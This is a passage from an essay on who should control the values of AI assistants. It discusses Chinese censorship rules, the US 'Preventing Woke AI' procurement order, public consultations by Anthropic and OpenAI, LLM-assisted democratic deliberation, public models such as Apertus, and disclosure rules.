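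These rules have affected deployed assistants. According to Peter, DeepSeek's model reportedly follows Chinese censorship guidelines. But DeepSeek released it with open weights, and the American company Perplexity soon retrained it to remove the censorship. Exit can therefore check governments too, at least for people beyond their reach.

The United States has used its buying power instead. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity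 and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. If the government ends a contract because a model breaks these principles, the supplier must pay the cost of removing it.

The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, and it says the government should hesitate to do so. The White House budget office issued guidance to agencies in December 2025. Suppliers can show compliance largely through documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of how they built and tested a model, without handing over its weights. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order has no expiry date, so it applies until a president revokes it or a court strikes it down.

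It is unclear how much the order has changed the answers that ordinary users receive. A developer could build a separate version for the government, but adjusting one model for everybody might be cheaper. Developers may also respond to political pressure even when the law doesn't require it. Peter notes that before Trump signed the order, Meta had announced that its open models would accommodate conservative views more than earlier versions did, which observers described as an attempt to please the administration.

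The American order uses a customer's power for a political purpose. It resembles Ward's decision to favor 15 subscribers over 200 free users, except that the favored customer is a single buyer with an enormous budget. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, which cover every public service and forbid whole categories of content.

Neither country's policy gives the people affected the equal control over assistants that Pettit would require. Chinese users can't vote out the officials who write the rules. Americans can replace their president and challenge orders in court, but Congress did not pass this order, and officials must interpret vague terms such as "ideological dogmas". Even a policy with majority support could impose one side's view of neutrality on everyone else. People with opposed politics could more easily agree on a rule requiring developers to disclose their instructions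 than on a list of bad doctrines.

### Asking the public

Developers have also tried asking people how assistants should behave. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, published an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an assistant and voted on one another's proposals. Roughly half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. In tests, the two models had similar abilities in language and mathematics and similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

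The trained model was only an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for Claude. But when it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one of the project's principles, which encouraged respect for disability rights. This changed a deployed assistant, but only slightly, and Anthropic alone decided which principle to take.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. Participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI used some of the disagreements to revise it, and rejected or postponed other changes. The effect on ChatGPT's answers is harder to establish than the effect on the Model Spec.

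*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) surveys more ambitious experiments, in which language models help run the consultation. In one, people discussed policies online, and a model drafted proposals from the statements that caused the least disagreement. Experts refined the drafts and participants voted on them. In another, called Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 wrote new statements and predicted how much each participant would support them. In a trial on abortion policy, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. A third project used a chatbot to interview people and reduce each conversation to a few values.

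Language models can help a large group find common ground, but Lazar and Manuali think they should not be used in formal democratic decisions. People may value taking part in a decision for its own sake, and a model that predicts their opinions can't do that for them. When people have conflicting interests, they also need a fair procedure they can inspect. Lazar and Manuali see more promise in using models to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

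Consultations about assistants have a further problem when an assistant summarises the results. If Ward used its own model to condense complaints about family care, the model might leave out the same considerations that are missing from its answers. Outsiders could check the summary only if Ward published the original comments.

Lazar and Manuali note that technology companies funded many of these projects and that critics might call them "democracy-washing", though they prefer to assess the projects on their merits. The fairer criticism of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations is that participants could only advise. The companies chose the questions and the participants, and could ignore the results. A well-chosen sample of 1,000 people can represent public opinion quite accurately, but even a perfect survey doesn't let the public demand an explanation later or reverse a decision that turned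 out badly.

### Public models and rules that widen choice

Governments can also give people more options without controlling the existing ones. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, point out that Switzerland, Singapore and Indonesia are building public alternatives to commercial AI, free of the profit motive. The Swiss model, Apertus, is available through a free service, and Sanders and Schneier encourage regular users of commercial assistants to try it.

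Apertus gives people another assistant, but this doesn't by itself change the answers of ChatGPT or Gemini. In principle, a public model could restrain commercial developers without winning many users, as Hearth did with Ward. But it would have to be good enough for dissatisfied users to accept as a substitute, and building such a model would be expensive. Sanders and Schneier suggest that American states could tax AI companies to pay for public services, including public media and technology.

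Public funding doesn't guarantee public control. A minister who could rewrite a national assistant's instructions might use it for propaganda. Peter suggests that governments might run their own systems to give voters reliable election information, but the party in power would have a conflict of interest. An independent board with published rules would reduce this danger. So would keeping private rivals available, because people could compare their answers with the government's.

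Structural rules change how companies compete or what they must reveal, but leave them free to choose their assistants' values. Examples include data portability and the European Commission's order to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants, which changed which assistants people could use there without changing what those assistants told them. Such rules suit Taylor's approach because they make exit easier without letting officials decide what assistants say. Taylor admits that even competition authorities need discretion, such as in choosing which companies to prosecute, but that is a much smaller power than deciding what counts as a neutral answer.

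Making it easier to switch assistants would do little for the residents of Ashby who never used the slanted one, but a disclosure rule would help them more. The town could require every developer to publish any instructions it gives its assistant about the referendum and to let independent researchers test the assistant's answers during the campaign. People who used other assistants, or none, could then learn about the slant and argue against it before the vote. Religious and political minorities could still keep assistants that shared their outlook.

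Such a rule would have gaps. A developer could slant its model's answers through training rather than through instructions it would have to publish, and researchers would struggle to test answers that varied with each user's history. But every resident, including Alice's father, would have an equal vote on whether to strengthen or repeal the rule.
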